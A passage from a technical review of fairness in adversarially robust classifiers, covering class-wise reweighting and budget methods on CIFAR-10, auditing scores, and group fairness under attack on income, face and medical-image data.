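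Similarity between classes cannot fully explain the disparity, however. Lee and colleagues trained two-class networks to tell birds from deer, horses or trucks, in order of increasing distance from birds. As distance increased, accuracy on birds rose and the disparity shrank, under both standard and adversarial training. But similarity is symmetric, so some other difference between the two classes must also contribute to one having lower accuracy than the other.

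Lee and colleagues combine the two causes in their own theorems. They assume one wide and one narrow class and prove that the disparity shrinks as the classes move apart. In the single-feature example, moving the means from ±3 to ±4 cuts the wide class's clean error after robust training from 4.7% to 0.8%, without changing its spread. A wide class is therefore at a serious disadvantage only when another class is close by.

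## Methods that even out robustness between classes

Evening out robustness between classes means accepting a slightly higher average error. In the earlier example of a narrow and a wide class, it means moving the threshold from −0.34, which minimises the average error under an attack of size 1, to −0.67, which makes the two classes' errors equal. Training would arrive at −0.67 with any one of these changes:

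- counting every error on the wide class twice;
- training the wide class against perturbations of 2.4 instead of 1;
- training the narrow class against perturbations of 0.55 instead of 1.

Moving the threshold all the way lowers the wide class's error under attack by 3 points and raises the average error by 0.6 points. Stopping at −0.5 lowers the wide class's error by 1.5 points and raises the average by only 0.15, because the average changes little near its minimum.

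A deep network has no single threshold, and nobody knows the right weights or budgets in advance, so the methods below adjust them during training.

### Changing the class weights

Fair Robust Learning (FRL), which Xu and colleagues proposed, starts from a network that has already had adversarial training. It requires that no class's clean error exceed the average by more than an allowance τ, such as 5 points, and sets a similar limit on the boundary error. Each round of its reweighting version works as follows:

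1. Measure every class's clean and boundary errors on 300 held-out images per class.
2. For each class i, update an extra weight φ (never below zero) for each type of error:
$$\varphi_i \leftarrow \varphi_i + \alpha\,(\text{error}_i - \text{average error} - \tau)$$
3. Train for another epoch with these weights in the loss.

If the clean error is 33.8% on cats and 15.5% on average, and α and τ are both 0.05, the extra weight for cats grows by 0.05 × (0.338 − 0.155 − 0.05), or about 0.007. The weights build up slowly, and FRL typically runs for 80 epochs or more.

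Worst-class training minimises the loss of the worst class instead of the average loss. Two such methods, WAT and CFOL, treat training as a game in which an opponent chooses the class weights. The opponent uses the Hedge algorithm, which multiplies each class's weight by an exponential function of its loss and then rescales the weights to add up to 1, so a class whose loss stays high soon gets most of the weight.

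Distributionally robust methods also look for the worst weights, but they limit how far the weights may stray from equality. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, derive a formula for these weights. Let $R_k$ be the loss of class k under attack, $\bar R$ the average over the K classes, s the standard deviation, and η the limit on inequality. The weight of class k is then

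$$w_k = \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \sqrt{\eta}\;\frac{R_k - \bar R}{s}\right)$$

Suppose four classes have losses of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.0, and η is 0.25. Their weights are then 0.12, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.45, which gives a weighted loss of 1.59. This equals the plain average, 1.4, plus √η times the standard deviation of the class losses. The method, CODAT (or CODA), minimises this sum for each batch of images. It closely resembles the remedy of Ma and colleagues, who add the variance of the class losses to the average.

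The formula is flawed because it can give a class a negative weight. With η = 0.5, this happens when the class's loss is more than 1.4 standard deviations below the average, and training then pushes that loss up. The class losses are also mostly noise on CIFAR-100, because a batch of 128 images contains only about one image of each class, compared with about 13 on CIFAR-10.

FAAL, a method from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, also calculates new weights for every batch:

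1. Perturb the images with PGD as usual.
2. For each class, average how far the probability of the strongest wrong class exceeds that of the correct one.
3. Find the class weights that make the weighted sum of these averages as large as possible, within a limit on how unequal the weights may be.
4. Apply the weights to the cross-entropy loss and update the network.

FAAL needs no held-out images, and the third step takes very little time. FAAL can also repair an existing robust network with two more epochs of training.

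### Changing the perturbation budget

Xu and colleagues found that extra weight alone did not make a class more robust. Raising the weight on the boundary error of the deer class to as much as 4.5 times that of the other classes lowered the boundary error but raised the clean error. Enlarging the training budget for deer by up to 2.5 times lowered the boundary error without raising the clean error.

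FRL's "remargin" step therefore multiplies a class's budget by exp(α × excess), where the excess is how far the class's boundary error exceeds the limit. With a boundary error of 55.9%, an average of 40.9% and the same α and τ as before, the excess is 0.10 and a budget of 8/255 grows by half a percent. Forty such rounds would raise it to 9.8/255. Xu and colleagues cap the budget at 16/255 to protect clean accuracy.

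Class-wise calibrated adversarial training (CFA), from 2023, moves the budgets in the opposite direction. It sets the budget of class k to

$$\varepsilon_k = (\lambda + t_k)\,\varepsilon$$

where $t_k$ is the network's recent robust accuracy on the class. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 8/255, a class with 30% robust accuracy trains at 6.4/255 and one with 80% at 10.4/255. In the two-class example, a smaller budget for the wide class would push the threshold the wrong way. But a network may learn little from perturbations that it has no chance of resisting, as the earlier experiments on boundary images suggest, so easing the attack on a hard class can still help. CFA also adjusts the TRADES weight β for each class, and it averages the network's weights only when results on held-out images are good enough.

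Balance adversarial training (BAT) adjusts attack strength for each class and spreads the attacks more evenly over the wrong classes. Lee and colleagues' DAFA raises the loss weight and attack budget for the harder of two similar classes and lowers both for the easier one. In their tests, changing only the weights or only the budgets raised worst-class accuracy.

### Changing what a student learns from a teacher

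In robust distillation, a small student network learns from the probabilities of a larger robust teacher. Fair-ARD gives more weight to vulnerable classes, like the methods above. ABSLD, described in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), changes the teacher's probabilities instead. In each update, it sharpens the targets for classes where the student's loss is above average and softens them for classes where it is below average.

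It does this by raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph the probabilities cat 0.60, dog 0.30 and frog 0.10. At T = 0.5 the student's targets are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which push it strongly towards "cat". At T = 2 they are 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, a much weaker push.

FERD, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *FERD*, designed for cases where the original training data are unavailable, leaves the soft labels alone. A generator produces artificial images, and FERD changes how many it makes of each class:

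1. Attack the current artificial images and measure, for each class, how far the teacher's score for the strongest wrong class exceeds its score for the correct one.
2. Turn these averages into sampling probabilities, so that weaker classes get more images.
3. Attack the new images with an extra term that spreads the wrong answers evenly over the classes.
4. Train the student to match the teacher on the clean and the attacked images.

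In one CIFAR-10 run, cats made up 31% of the artificial images instead of 10%. The reweighting raised the student's average accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 55.1% and its worst-class accuracy under PGD from 34.6% to 38.6%, but lowered its average clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

### What the average pays for the worst class

Two studies tested several of these methods on CIFAR-10 using similar 18-layer networks, AutoAttack and a budget of 8/255. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-class accuracy, in percent. The CFA and FAAL rows show the versions built on TRADES.

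| Training | Clean, Zhi and colleagues | Robust, Zhi and colleagues | Clean, Zhang and colleagues | Robust, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 83.8 / 65.4 | 47.0 / 18.8 | 82.7 / 55.8 | 47.4 / 12.9 |
| TRADES | 82.4 / 68.3 | 49.5 / 24.5 | 82.5 / 66.1 | 49.1 / 20.7 |
| FRL, both steps | 83.5 / 71.1 | 46.1 / 26.4 | – | – |
| BAT | 86.5 / 75.2 | 44.9 / 21.9 | – | – |
| CFOL | 81.4 / 64.7 | 43.0 / 22.1 | – | – |
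| WAT | 80.1 / 65.2 | 46.8 / 30.9 | 80.4 / 66.0 | 46.2 / 30.7 |
| CODAT | 80.6 / 66.4 | 46.6 / 32.3 | – | – |
| CFA | – | – | 80.4 / 66.2 | 50.1 / 26.5 |
| FAAL | – | – | 81.6 / 68.9 | 48.5 / 33.6 |

Comparisons across the two studies are unreliable because their worst-class figures for plain adversarial training differ by six points, although their figures for WAT agree closely. Small differences within one study also mean little. A CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so a worst-class accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 1.5 points from chance alone. CODAT's 1.4-point lead over WAT is within that range. Lee and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging the last five epochs of three runs.

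The table gives a rough price for fairness. Measured against TRADES in the same study, the methods give up the following amounts of average robust accuracy:

| Method | Worst-class gain | Average loss | Loss per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRL | 1.9 points | 3.4 points | 1.8 |
| WAT, in the study by Zhi and colleagues | 6.4 points | 2.7 points | 0.4 |
| CODAT | 7.8 points | 2.9 points | 0.4 |
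| WAT, in the study by Zhang and colleagues | 10.0 points | 2.9 points | 0.3 |
| FAAL | 12.9 points | 0.6 points | 0.04 |
| CFA | 5.8 points | none (gains 1.1) | none |

BAT and CFOL are left out because their worst classes did worse than TRADES's worst class. WAT, CODAT and CFA each lose about two points of average clean accuracy, while FAAL loses one and FRL gains one.

Comparing FAAL and CFA with the TRADES baseline understates how much average accuracy they lose for each point gained on the worst class, because both average the network's weights over training and TRADES does not. Weight averaging usually improves robust accuracy by itself. Comparing FAAL with CFA is fairer. FAAL is 7.1 points higher on the worst class and 1.6 points lower on average, so it loses about 0.2 points of average accuracy for each point gained on the worst class.

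In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a wide network, already trained with TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation, for two epochs with FAAL and the same kind of weight perturbation. Average clean accuracy rose by 1.4 points. Under AutoAttack, worst-class accuracy rose from 25.8% to 37.0% and average accuracy fell from 56.2% to 53.9%, so the network again lost about 0.2 points of average robust accuracy for each point it gained in the worst class. The best of these methods seem to lose between 0.2 and 0.4 points for each point gained.

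The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of method. Measured against plain adversarial training, CODAT gains 13.5 points in the worst class for 0.4 points of the average, a price of only 0.03. Zhi and colleagues use this baseline for their "fairness elasticity coefficient":

$$\text{FEC} = \exp\big(\text{relative gain in the worst class} - \text{relative loss in the average}\big)$$

Relative gains are a poor measure when the worst class starts near zero. On CIFAR-100, the worst class has a robust accuracy of 1% under plain adversarial training, or one correct test image out of 100. One more correct image doubles that accuracy and raises the coefficient from 1 to about 2.7 if the average stays the same.

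### Perturbations that lower the loss

All the methods so far perturb every image in the direction that raises its loss. In *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, Zhou, Yang and Wu suggest perturbing some images in the direction that lowers it. An anti-adversary is the version of an image, within the allowed distance, on which the current network has the lowest loss. The network can fit this version more easily than the original.

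Their theory uses Xu and colleagues' model of a narrow and a wide Gaussian class with opposite means, a linear classifier and unlimited data. The narrow, easy class has a training budget of ε and the wide class has a budget of ρε. Both budgets are smaller than the distance of each mean from zero in every feature. They prove that, if the spreads of the two classes are not too different, raising ρ lowers the clean and robust errors of the wide class and raises both errors for the narrow class. The same holds if the narrow class moves away from the boundary instead of towards it.

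The paper extends the argument to two other cases. If the classes have equal spreads but one is rarer, a larger budget for the rare class reduces its errors. If some labels in one class are wrong, ordinary adversarial training on the mislabelled examples does extra harm, and anti-adversarial perturbations of those examples reduce that harm.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that mixing the two directions gives a better trade-off between robustness and generalisation (meaning clean accuracy), because it can move the boundary further than adversarial perturbations alone. But being able to move the boundary further does not in itself improve the trade-off. In their model, every method only shifts the boundary without changing its orientation, and class weights can shift it too. In the single-feature example, the errors become equal when the narrow class still has an adversarial budget of 0.55. Moving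 that class away from the boundary by 1 would put the threshold at about −1.8, and an attack of size 1 would then fool the classifier on 41% of the narrow class and 3% of the wide one.

The argument is stronger for wrong labels, because perturbing a mislabelled image towards lower loss reduces its influence. Their method, CAAT, tries to find such images automatically. A small second network looks at each image's loss, margin and four other measurements, and decides how much weight to give its adversarial and its anti-adversarial version. This second network learns from a trial update:

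1. Update a copy of the classifier using the current weights.
2. Measure the copy's loss on a small set of images with reliable labels.
3. Adjust the second network so that the trial update would have reduced that loss further.
4. Update the real classifier with the new weights.

On CIFAR-10, CAAT's average robust error was 29.3% and its worst-class robust error was 44.4%, compared with 52.7% and 69.5% for FRL. Its average clean error was also lower, at 13.9% against 17.0%. These results are hard to believe because they imply 71% robust accuracy for an 18-layer network trained without extra data. Similar networks score around 50%, and Bartoldson and colleagues needed a far larger network and 500 million generated images to reach 74%. Zhou and colleagues measured robust error with a ten-step attack. In their comparison, adding anti-adversaries cut the robust error from 51.9% to 29.3%, so the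 anti-adversaries may have made this attack fail without making the network much more robust. Only a test with AutoAttack or a tailored attack could rule that out.

### Is there a three-way trade-off?

Benz, Zhang and colleagues, in *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers*, claim that clean accuracy, robustness and fairness all conflict with one another. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a simple rule that lowers the weight of every class with above-average accuracy and raises the weight of the others. Each cell gives average and worst-class accuracy, with robust accuracy measured under ten-step PGD:

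| Network | Clean, adversarial training | Clean, with reweighting | Robust, adversarial training | Robust, with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 79.8% / 51.9% | 76.5% / 70.5% | 47.8% / 16.3% | 39.2% / 27.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 86.3% / 74.9% | 80.7% / 77.7% | 43.8% / 17.5% | 34.3% / 20.9% |

The wide network's robust accuracy rose 3.4 points in the worst class but fell 9.5 points on average, mostly because it did worse on the easy classes. After standard training, the same rule lowered its clean accuracy by 2.5 points and did not improve the worst class. Much of this loss comes from the rule rather than from fairness itself, since later methods lose far less accuracy.

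If a classifier already has the lowest possible average error under attack, helping its worst class can't reduce that average. This limit doesn't apply to clean error. In the two-class example, moving the threshold from −0.34 to −0.67 raises the average error under attack but lowers the average clean error from 2.6% to 2.2%. BAT shows a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Its average and worst-class clean accuracy are both higher than those of plain adversarial training, but its average robust accuracy is lower.

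Trained networks are also not the best possible classifiers, so clean accuracy, average robustness and worst-class robustness can all improve together. On SVHN, Xu and colleagues used both steps of FRL to reduce the average clean error from 9.4% to 7.7%, the average robust error from 46.4% to 43.9%, and the worst-class robust error from 73.7% to 64.0%. Some of this gain may come from FRL's additional training. Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 with their variance penalty. The standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes fell from about 11.3 points to 10.3, while the average rose from 22.5% to 22.8%. These changes are small, but under a strict trade-off the average would have fallen.

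The hardest classes may need something other than rebalancing training between classes. In *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, Ahn tested FRL and CFA on CIFAR-100 with a small network. Compared with TRADES, FRL raised the worst class's clean accuracy from 11% to 18% and its robust accuracy from 0% to 1%, but lowered average clean accuracy by 4.0 points and average robust accuracy by 3.7 points. CFA left the worst class at 0% robust accuracy.

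Fox was one of the hard classes. With a training budget of 1/255, the network correctly classified over 80% of attacked fox images in the training set but none of those in the test set. Robust accuracy on foxes stayed below 5% at every budget Ahn tried. The network had memorised the fox images it trained on, and giving them more weight adds no information about other foxes. More fox images might help, as extra data did for average accuracy.

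### Auditing a finished model

Shah and colleagues compared their 17 CIFAR-10 models with GF-Score (April 2026), which audits a finished model class by class. For an image with correct class y, it takes the model's class probabilities p and calculates

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\Big(p_y - \max_{j\ne y} p_j,\; 0\Big)$$

GF-Score takes a per-image score, which is zero for a misclassified image and at most 1.25, and averages it over the images of each class. The images can come from a test set or a generator. GF-Score reports the range of the class averages, their Gini coefficient, the lowest average, and the overall mean minus half the range. Subtracting half the range moved one CIFAR-10 model from second to fifth among 17.

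The value g(x) cannot be a certified lower bound on the ℓ2 change needed to alter an ordinary network's answer, although Shah and colleagues describe it as one. Dividing the network's raw scores by a small temperature pushes the probability of the top class towards 1 without changing any answer. For every correctly classified image, g(x) then approaches 1.25. If g(x) were a valid bound, no ℓ2 change smaller than that could cause an error, but changes of size 0.5 can make standard CIFAR-10 networks misclassify practically every image. The factor √(π/2) matches a theorem about functions averaged over Gaussian noise, so a guarantee of this kind would apply to a smoothed version of the network.

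GF-Score tunes the temperature so that the models' scores match the order of their clean accuracies as closely as possible, which assumes that more accurate models are more robust. On ImageNet, this raised one model's average score from 0.545 to 0.800 without changing any of its predictions. On CIFAR-10, it improved the rank correlation with RobustBench's robust accuracies from 0.66 to 0.87. The score is therefore useful for ranking models quickly, but it does not prove that a model is safe.

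A class average would also be a poor guide to the robustness of individual images, even with a valid bound. An average of 0.3 could mean that every image withstands a change of 0.3, or that a third withstand 0.9 and the rest have no protection.

Sampling error also limits the comparison of classes. Shah and colleagues prove that, with 1,000 images in each of ten classes, all the class averages are within 0.069 of their true values with 95% confidence. The range between the best and worst class can then be off by 0.137, more than the 0.111 range measured for the most even CIFAR-10 model. On ImageNet, which has 50 test images per class, the error in each class average under the same formula can be about 0.4. Two of the five ImageNet models scored 0.000 on a class, meaning that they gave almost none of its images the correct label with any confidence.

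## Fairness between social groups

Group fairness compares a model's results for people who differ in a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age, rather than its accuracy across output classes. Most of the research concerns yes-or-no decisions in which the positive prediction is the favourable one, for example that a person earns a high income or will repay a loan.

The word "adversarial" has a second meaning in this field. Adversarial debiasing, the subject of *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), trains a second network to predict the protected attribute from the classifier's output, and trains the classifier to make that prediction harder. The method does not perturb inputs and is not meant to improve robustness.

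### Measures that can disagree

For each group, let the positive-prediction rate (PPR) be the share of its members who get the favourable answer. The true-positive rate (TPR) is that share among members whose true label is positive, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is that share among members whose true label is negative. Three common measures compare groups 0 and 1:

$$\text{demographic parity difference} = \text{PPR}_0 - \text{PPR}_1$$
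$$\text{equal opportunity difference} = \text{TPR}_0 - \text{TPR}_1$$
$$\text{equalised odds distance} = |\text{TPR}_0 - \text{TPR}_1| + |\text{FPR}_0 - \text{FPR}_1|$$

The last formula is equivalent to the one in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), which uses false-negative rates. A classifier satisfies equalised odds when the distance is zero.

The measures can disagree because the positive-prediction rate mixes correct and incorrect decisions. If π is a group's base rate, the share of its members whose true label is positive, then

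$$\text{PPR} = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

Here is an extreme case with equal base rates:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| True-positive rate | 50% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 50% |
| Positive-prediction rate | 25% | 25% |

A classifier can have a demographic parity difference of zero even when the only people who get the favourable answer are those who deserve it in group 0 and those who don't in group 1. In this example, the equal opportunity difference is 50 points and the equalised odds distance is 100. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) proves that under exact demographic parity, the equal opportunity difference can take any value up to 100 points in either direction.

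The opposite disagreement is more common in practice. A perfect classifier has no gap in opportunity or odds, but its parity difference equals the difference in base rates. Buselli (2025), in *No Metric Is an Island*, counts this as a disadvantage of demographic parity. In Adult, a set of US census records that researchers often use to study fairness, about 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000 a year. A classifier that predicted perfectly who earns more than this would have a parity difference of about 20 percentage points.

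### Biased decisions, biased attacks and unequal exposure

Attacks make it necessary to separate three problems:

- The model's decisions on clean inputs may favour one group.
- An attack may open or widen a gap between groups.
- One group's inputs may need smaller perturbations to change the model's answer, whether or not anyone attacks.

Any of these can occur without the others. Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in both groups, and every decision is equally hard to change. An attacker who pushes one group's scores up and the other's down can still create a large gap in approval rates. But if one group's applicants lie closer to the decision boundary, even an attacker who ignores group membership will harm that group more, and so will random errors in the data.

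*To be Robust and to be Fair* (Chai and Wang, 2023) studies attacks on fairness. The attacker uses PGD to raise the model's score for members of the advantaged group and lower it for everyone else. On clean photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a classifier's true-positive rates for younger and older people differed by only 0.03, so an audit would have found almost no unfairness. Perturbations of ε = 0.1 increased the difference to 0.86.

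Ordinary adversarial training should give some protection against this fairness attack. For disadvantaged people with a positive label and advantaged people with a negative one, the attack pushes the model towards the wrong answer, as an attack on accuracy does. For everyone else, it pushes the model towards the right answer. For instance, it can widen the gap between groups by making the model accept advantaged people it had wrongly rejected, which adversarial training does not directly prevent.

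For these cases, Chai and Wang prove that if a wrongly rejected person in one group closely resembles a wrongly rejected person in the other, and the model's gradient changes slowly, the attack must affect both to a similar degree. The bound on the difference loosens as the two people become less alike and as the number of features grows, so it may be of little use for photographs.

Attackers can also make a model unfair by tampering with its training data. Zeng, Yue and colleagues, in *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition*, imperceptibly altered training photographs to bias face classifiers against a chosen group. Robustness to perturbed test images does not protect against this attack. Perturbations can also reduce bias. *Fairness-aware Adversarial Perturbation Towards Bias Mitigation for Deployed Deep Models* (2022) describes a way to alter input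 images so that an existing classifier's answers depend less on gender.

### Whose photographs are easier to attack

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, looked for unequal exposure in two collections of face photographs. UTKFace is labelled by race, gender and age, and Adience by gender and age. The networks had to sort the faces into age groups, five for UTKFace and eight for Adience. Nanda and colleagues call this task itself flawed and use it only to show that the problem exists.

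For a group P and a distance τ, they calculate

$$I_P(\tau) = \text{share of } P \text{ that the model classifies correctly and that lies further than } \tau \text{ from the boundary}$$

They plot this share against τ and compare the area under the curve for the group with the area for everyone else. A smaller area means the group's images are easier to attack.

Calculating the exact distance to the boundary isn't feasible for a deep network, so they estimated it in three ways. Two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, search for a small ℓ2 change that alters the network's prediction, and the size of that change is an upper bound on the distance. Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound, but for a version of the network that averages its predictions over noisy copies of the image. The distance can be calculated exactly for logistic regression, so they used that to check the estimates. Across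 151 groups, most of them output classes, each attack matched the exact calculation in 125 cases on whether the group was more or less robust than the rest. Smoothing matched it in only 101, compared with about 75 expected from guessing.

Nanda and colleagues then tested five well-known architectures pretrained on ImageNet and a small network without pretraining. On UTKFace, every model was less robust on photographs of Black people than on the rest, while models tended to be more robust on photographs of Asian people. Models were also less robust on faces aged 40 to 60 and more robust on faces under 15. Results for ages 15 to 25 and over 60 varied by architecture. On Adience, robustness differed very little between men and women. Nanda and colleagues conclude that both the data and the model contribute to these disparities, since robustness is lower for some groups in every network and for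 others only in some.

Clean accuracy could explain part of the race differences, because the curve counts a misclassified image as having no robustness. A group with lower clean accuracy therefore scores lower even if its correctly classified images are as far from the boundary as those of other groups. Age could also explain part of the differences, because a racial group with more photographs of children would look more robust.

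Adding a penalty to the training loss made the two groups' distances to the decision boundary more similar. The penalty compares the share of each group whose distance exceeds τ, estimating distance as the absolute value of the model's score divided by the norm of its gradient. But the audited networks had standard training, so the study does not show whether adversarial training would narrow or widen the differences between groups.

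AI4Europe's *Subgroup-Robustness* describes a similar pattern in variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. Attacks caused more misclassifications for some groups, such as older women, than for others.

Making a network fairer on clean inputs can make it easier to attack. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) trained networks to recognise ethnicity in UTKFace photographs under increasingly strict fairness requirements. The inputs' average distance to the decision boundary fell sharply, and the boundary error was up to 9% higher than without the requirements. A model that passes a fairness audit may therefore need to be tested separately for robustness.

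### Adversarial training on income data

The most direct evidence on adversarial training and protected groups comes from the Adult data and seems contradictory at first. Sooksatra and Rivas reported in 2021 that adversarial training worsened a measure of unfairness based on equalised odds. In 2026, Rivas and Frank found that it prevented most of the increase in the parity gap that an attack causes, and barely changed the gap on clean data.

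Rivas and Frank used 45,222 records and two small models: logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. Neither model received a person's sex as an input. The attacker could change six numerical features, including age, years of education and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each, or about four years for age.

The table gives averages over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on high earners and accuracy on low earners, so a model that gives everyone the same answer scores 50%. The gaps are the men's rate minus the women's, in percentage points. The rows with a parity budget show a version of adversarial training that also limits the difference between men and women.

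| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, clean / attacked | Parity gap, clean / attacked | Opportunity gap, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, standard | 76.5% / 64.1% | 19.0 / 23.9 | 12.2 / 14.0 |
| Logistic, adversarial | 74.0% / 71.9% | 18.5 / 19.2 | 17.3 / 16.1 |
| Logistic, adversarial with parity budget | 69.1% / 67.3% | 9.1 / 9.2 | −3.0 / −2.7 |
| Network, standard | 78.3% / 62.8% | 18.6 / 24.2 | 8.0 / 6.4 |
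| Network, adversarial | 77.5% / 74.2% | 18.3 / 18.9 | 8.7 / 9.9 |
| Network, adversarial with parity budget | 74.3% / 71.1% | 10.0 / 9.6 | −8.7 / −9.8 |

The attack widened the parity gap by 4.9 points for the standard logistic regression and 5.6 points for the standard network. After adversarial training, it widened the gap by only 0.7 and 0.6 points, reductions of 86% and 90%. The gap on clean data stayed above 18 points for both models. This is unsurprising because adversarial training only makes a model's decisions harder to change, and its loss does not include sex. The clean gap is also close to the 20 points a perfect classifier would have, so it does not by itself show that the models make more mistakes about women.

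The results for the opportunity gap are different, and closer to the result from 2021. Adversarial training widened this gap in all four comparisons in the table, by five points for logistic regression on clean data and by less than one for the network. These averages vary by four or five points between runs, so the smaller changes could be noise. Both findings can still be correct, because equalised odds includes the difference in true-positive rates, which adversarial training can widen without changing parity.

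Other experiments differ on whether robust training helps or harms fairness. *Fast And Fair* (2023) reports an artificial two-feature example in which robust training cut the parity gap from 0.152 to 0.025 and almost eliminated the difference in false-positive rates between the groups, but lowered test accuracy from 78% to 73%. *Fast & Fair* (2024), a fuller account, reports that very small perturbations may make fairness worse while larger ones improve it, and that results on Adult were mixed. For text classifiers, Buselli cites a study in which provably robust training methods improved fairness.

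When the gap between groups shrinks, part of the improvement may come from a loss of accuracy. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by all three measures, but it is useless.

### A limit on the parity gap

Since adversarial training left the clean parity gap in place, Rivas and Frank added an explicit limit. Let $\bar p_0$ and $\bar p_1$ be the average probabilities of a high income that the model gives to attacked records of men and women. Training must satisfy

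$$(\bar p_0 - \bar p_1)^2 \le \tau$$

The budget τ applies to a squared difference, so τ = 0.015 allows the averages to differ by about 12 points. Training enforces the limit as follows:

1. In each update, add a penalty to the adversarial loss, based on how far the squared gap exceeds τ.
2. After each pass through the data, attack the whole training set again and measure the excess.
3. Raise the weight of the penalty by the size of the excess. If the excess has not fallen to a quarter of its previous value, also double a second weight that punishes violations only.
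4. From all the checkpoints that meet the limit on held-out records, keep the one with the lowest loss under attack.

The limit concerns probabilities, but the parity gap counts yes-or-no decisions, so meeting the budget does not guarantee a particular gap.

With a budget of τ = 0.015, the parity gap under attack fell by about half in both models. Balanced accuracy under attack also fell, by 4.6 points for logistic regression and 3.1 for the network, but both still did better under attack than the standard models. Most of the loss of accuracy on clean data came from enforcing parity. Adversarial training alone had lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points for logistic regression and 0.7 for the network, and the budget lowered it by a further 4.9 and 3.2.

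Stricter budgets cost much more. These are the results under attack at the two ends of the range that Rivas and Frank tested:

| Model | Budget τ | Parity gap | Balanced accuracy | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.025 | 15.4 | 70.7% | 9.8 |
| Logistic | 0.005 | 0.3 | 59.0% | −19.9 |
| Network | 0.025 | 14.8 | 73.1% | 1.8 |
| Network | 0.005 | 2.9 | 67.0% | −22.5 |

At the strictest budget, logistic regression almost eliminates the parity gap but loses about three-fifths of its advantage over a constant answer.

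The opportunity gap changes sign as the budget tightens. Men with high incomes are more likely than women with high incomes to get the correct prediction under a loose budget, but less likely under a strict one. For logistic regression on clean data, men's true-positive rate was 17.3 points higher than women's before Rivas and Frank imposed the budget. With τ = 0.015, men's rate fell by 15.8 points and women's rose by 4.5, which left women's rate 3.0 points higher.

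Rivas and Frank state this as a theorem. If the gap is e at first and the two true-positive rates then change by Δ₀ and Δ₁, it reverses exactly when

$$\Delta_1 - \Delta_0 > e$$

The groups' different base rates explain why the rates moved so far. Subtraction alone does not, because any reversal satisfies it. Suppose a model gives 15% of men and 15% of women a positive prediction, with a false-positive rate of 5% in each group. Because 31% of the men but only 11% of the women have high incomes, the model must correctly identify about 37% of the high-income men and 96% of the high-income women. A strict parity requirement therefore shifts the opportunity gap in women's favour, with or without an attacker.

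Most of the change came from giving men fewer positive predictions. With τ = 0.015, the share of men receiving positive predictions fell by 8.4 percentage points with logistic regression and 6.4 with the network, while the share of women rose by 1.0 and 1.8 points. If a positive prediction meant getting a loan, parity would come mostly from refusing loans to more men, and few additional women would get one.

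No single budget produces equal opportunity. The average gap in equal opportunity crosses zero between different values of τ in the two models, and near the crossing the variation between runs is larger than the average gap. The gap crossed zero in only 18 of the 24 individual sequences of budgets.

The experiment is also small, with one dataset, two simple models and three runs. The attacker cannot change the 96 inputs that encode categories such as occupation and family relationship, and some of those, like "husband" and "wife", practically reveal a person's sex.

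The training attack was also weaker than its nominal budget. It started from the clean record and took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move each feature by at most 0.10, although the limit was 0.3. The test attack used the full 0.3, but it had a single random start and was designed to cause errors. An attack designed to widen the gap, like Chai and Wang's, could widen it more. Rivas and Frank also did not train a standard model under the same parity budget, so their results don't show whether adversarial training increases or decreases the accuracy lost to parity.

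### Faces and medical images

The evidence for deep networks is thinner still. *Fair Robust Active Learning by Joint Inconsistency* provides closely related evidence from images of faces. It describes a method for choosing which images people should label next, which selects images when a standard and a robust model disagree on them or an attack changes the prediction. This method gave fairer accuracy on clean images and fairer robustness under PGD across sensitive groups than other ways of choosing images. Because the comparison is between ways of choosing images, it doesn't show how the effects of adversarial training on a group differ from those of standard training.

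Medical researchers have measured unfairness on clean images in detail. *CheXclusion* (2020) compares the true-positive rates of chest X-ray classifiers by sex, age, race and type of insurance. It warns that collecting more data from disadvantaged patients may not be enough to protect them. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) extends such tests to skin and eye images and to X-rays from other datasets. For the label "no finding", it compares false-positive rates, because a false positive means that a sick patient has been classified as healthy. The study trained its networks either in the standard way or with one of five methods for reducing unfairness or reliance on misleading clues.

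The closest evidence on how adversarial training affects fairness between social groups comes from ordinary image augmentation. *Drop the shortcuts* trained classifiers on altered copies of chest X-rays to stop them from relying on signs of a patient's race, age or sex. Differences in error rate shrank by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. The worst-case perturbations used in adversarial training might also suppress these signs, but they might erase faint traces of disease too, which could harm some groups more than others.

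The data for a direct test already exist. *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* lists two collections of chest X-rays that record patients' age, sex and race: MIMIC-CXR, with 371,858 images, and CheXpert, with 224,316. A researcher could train the same network on either collection with and without adversarial training, then compare each group's true-positive and false-positive rates on clean and attacked images.

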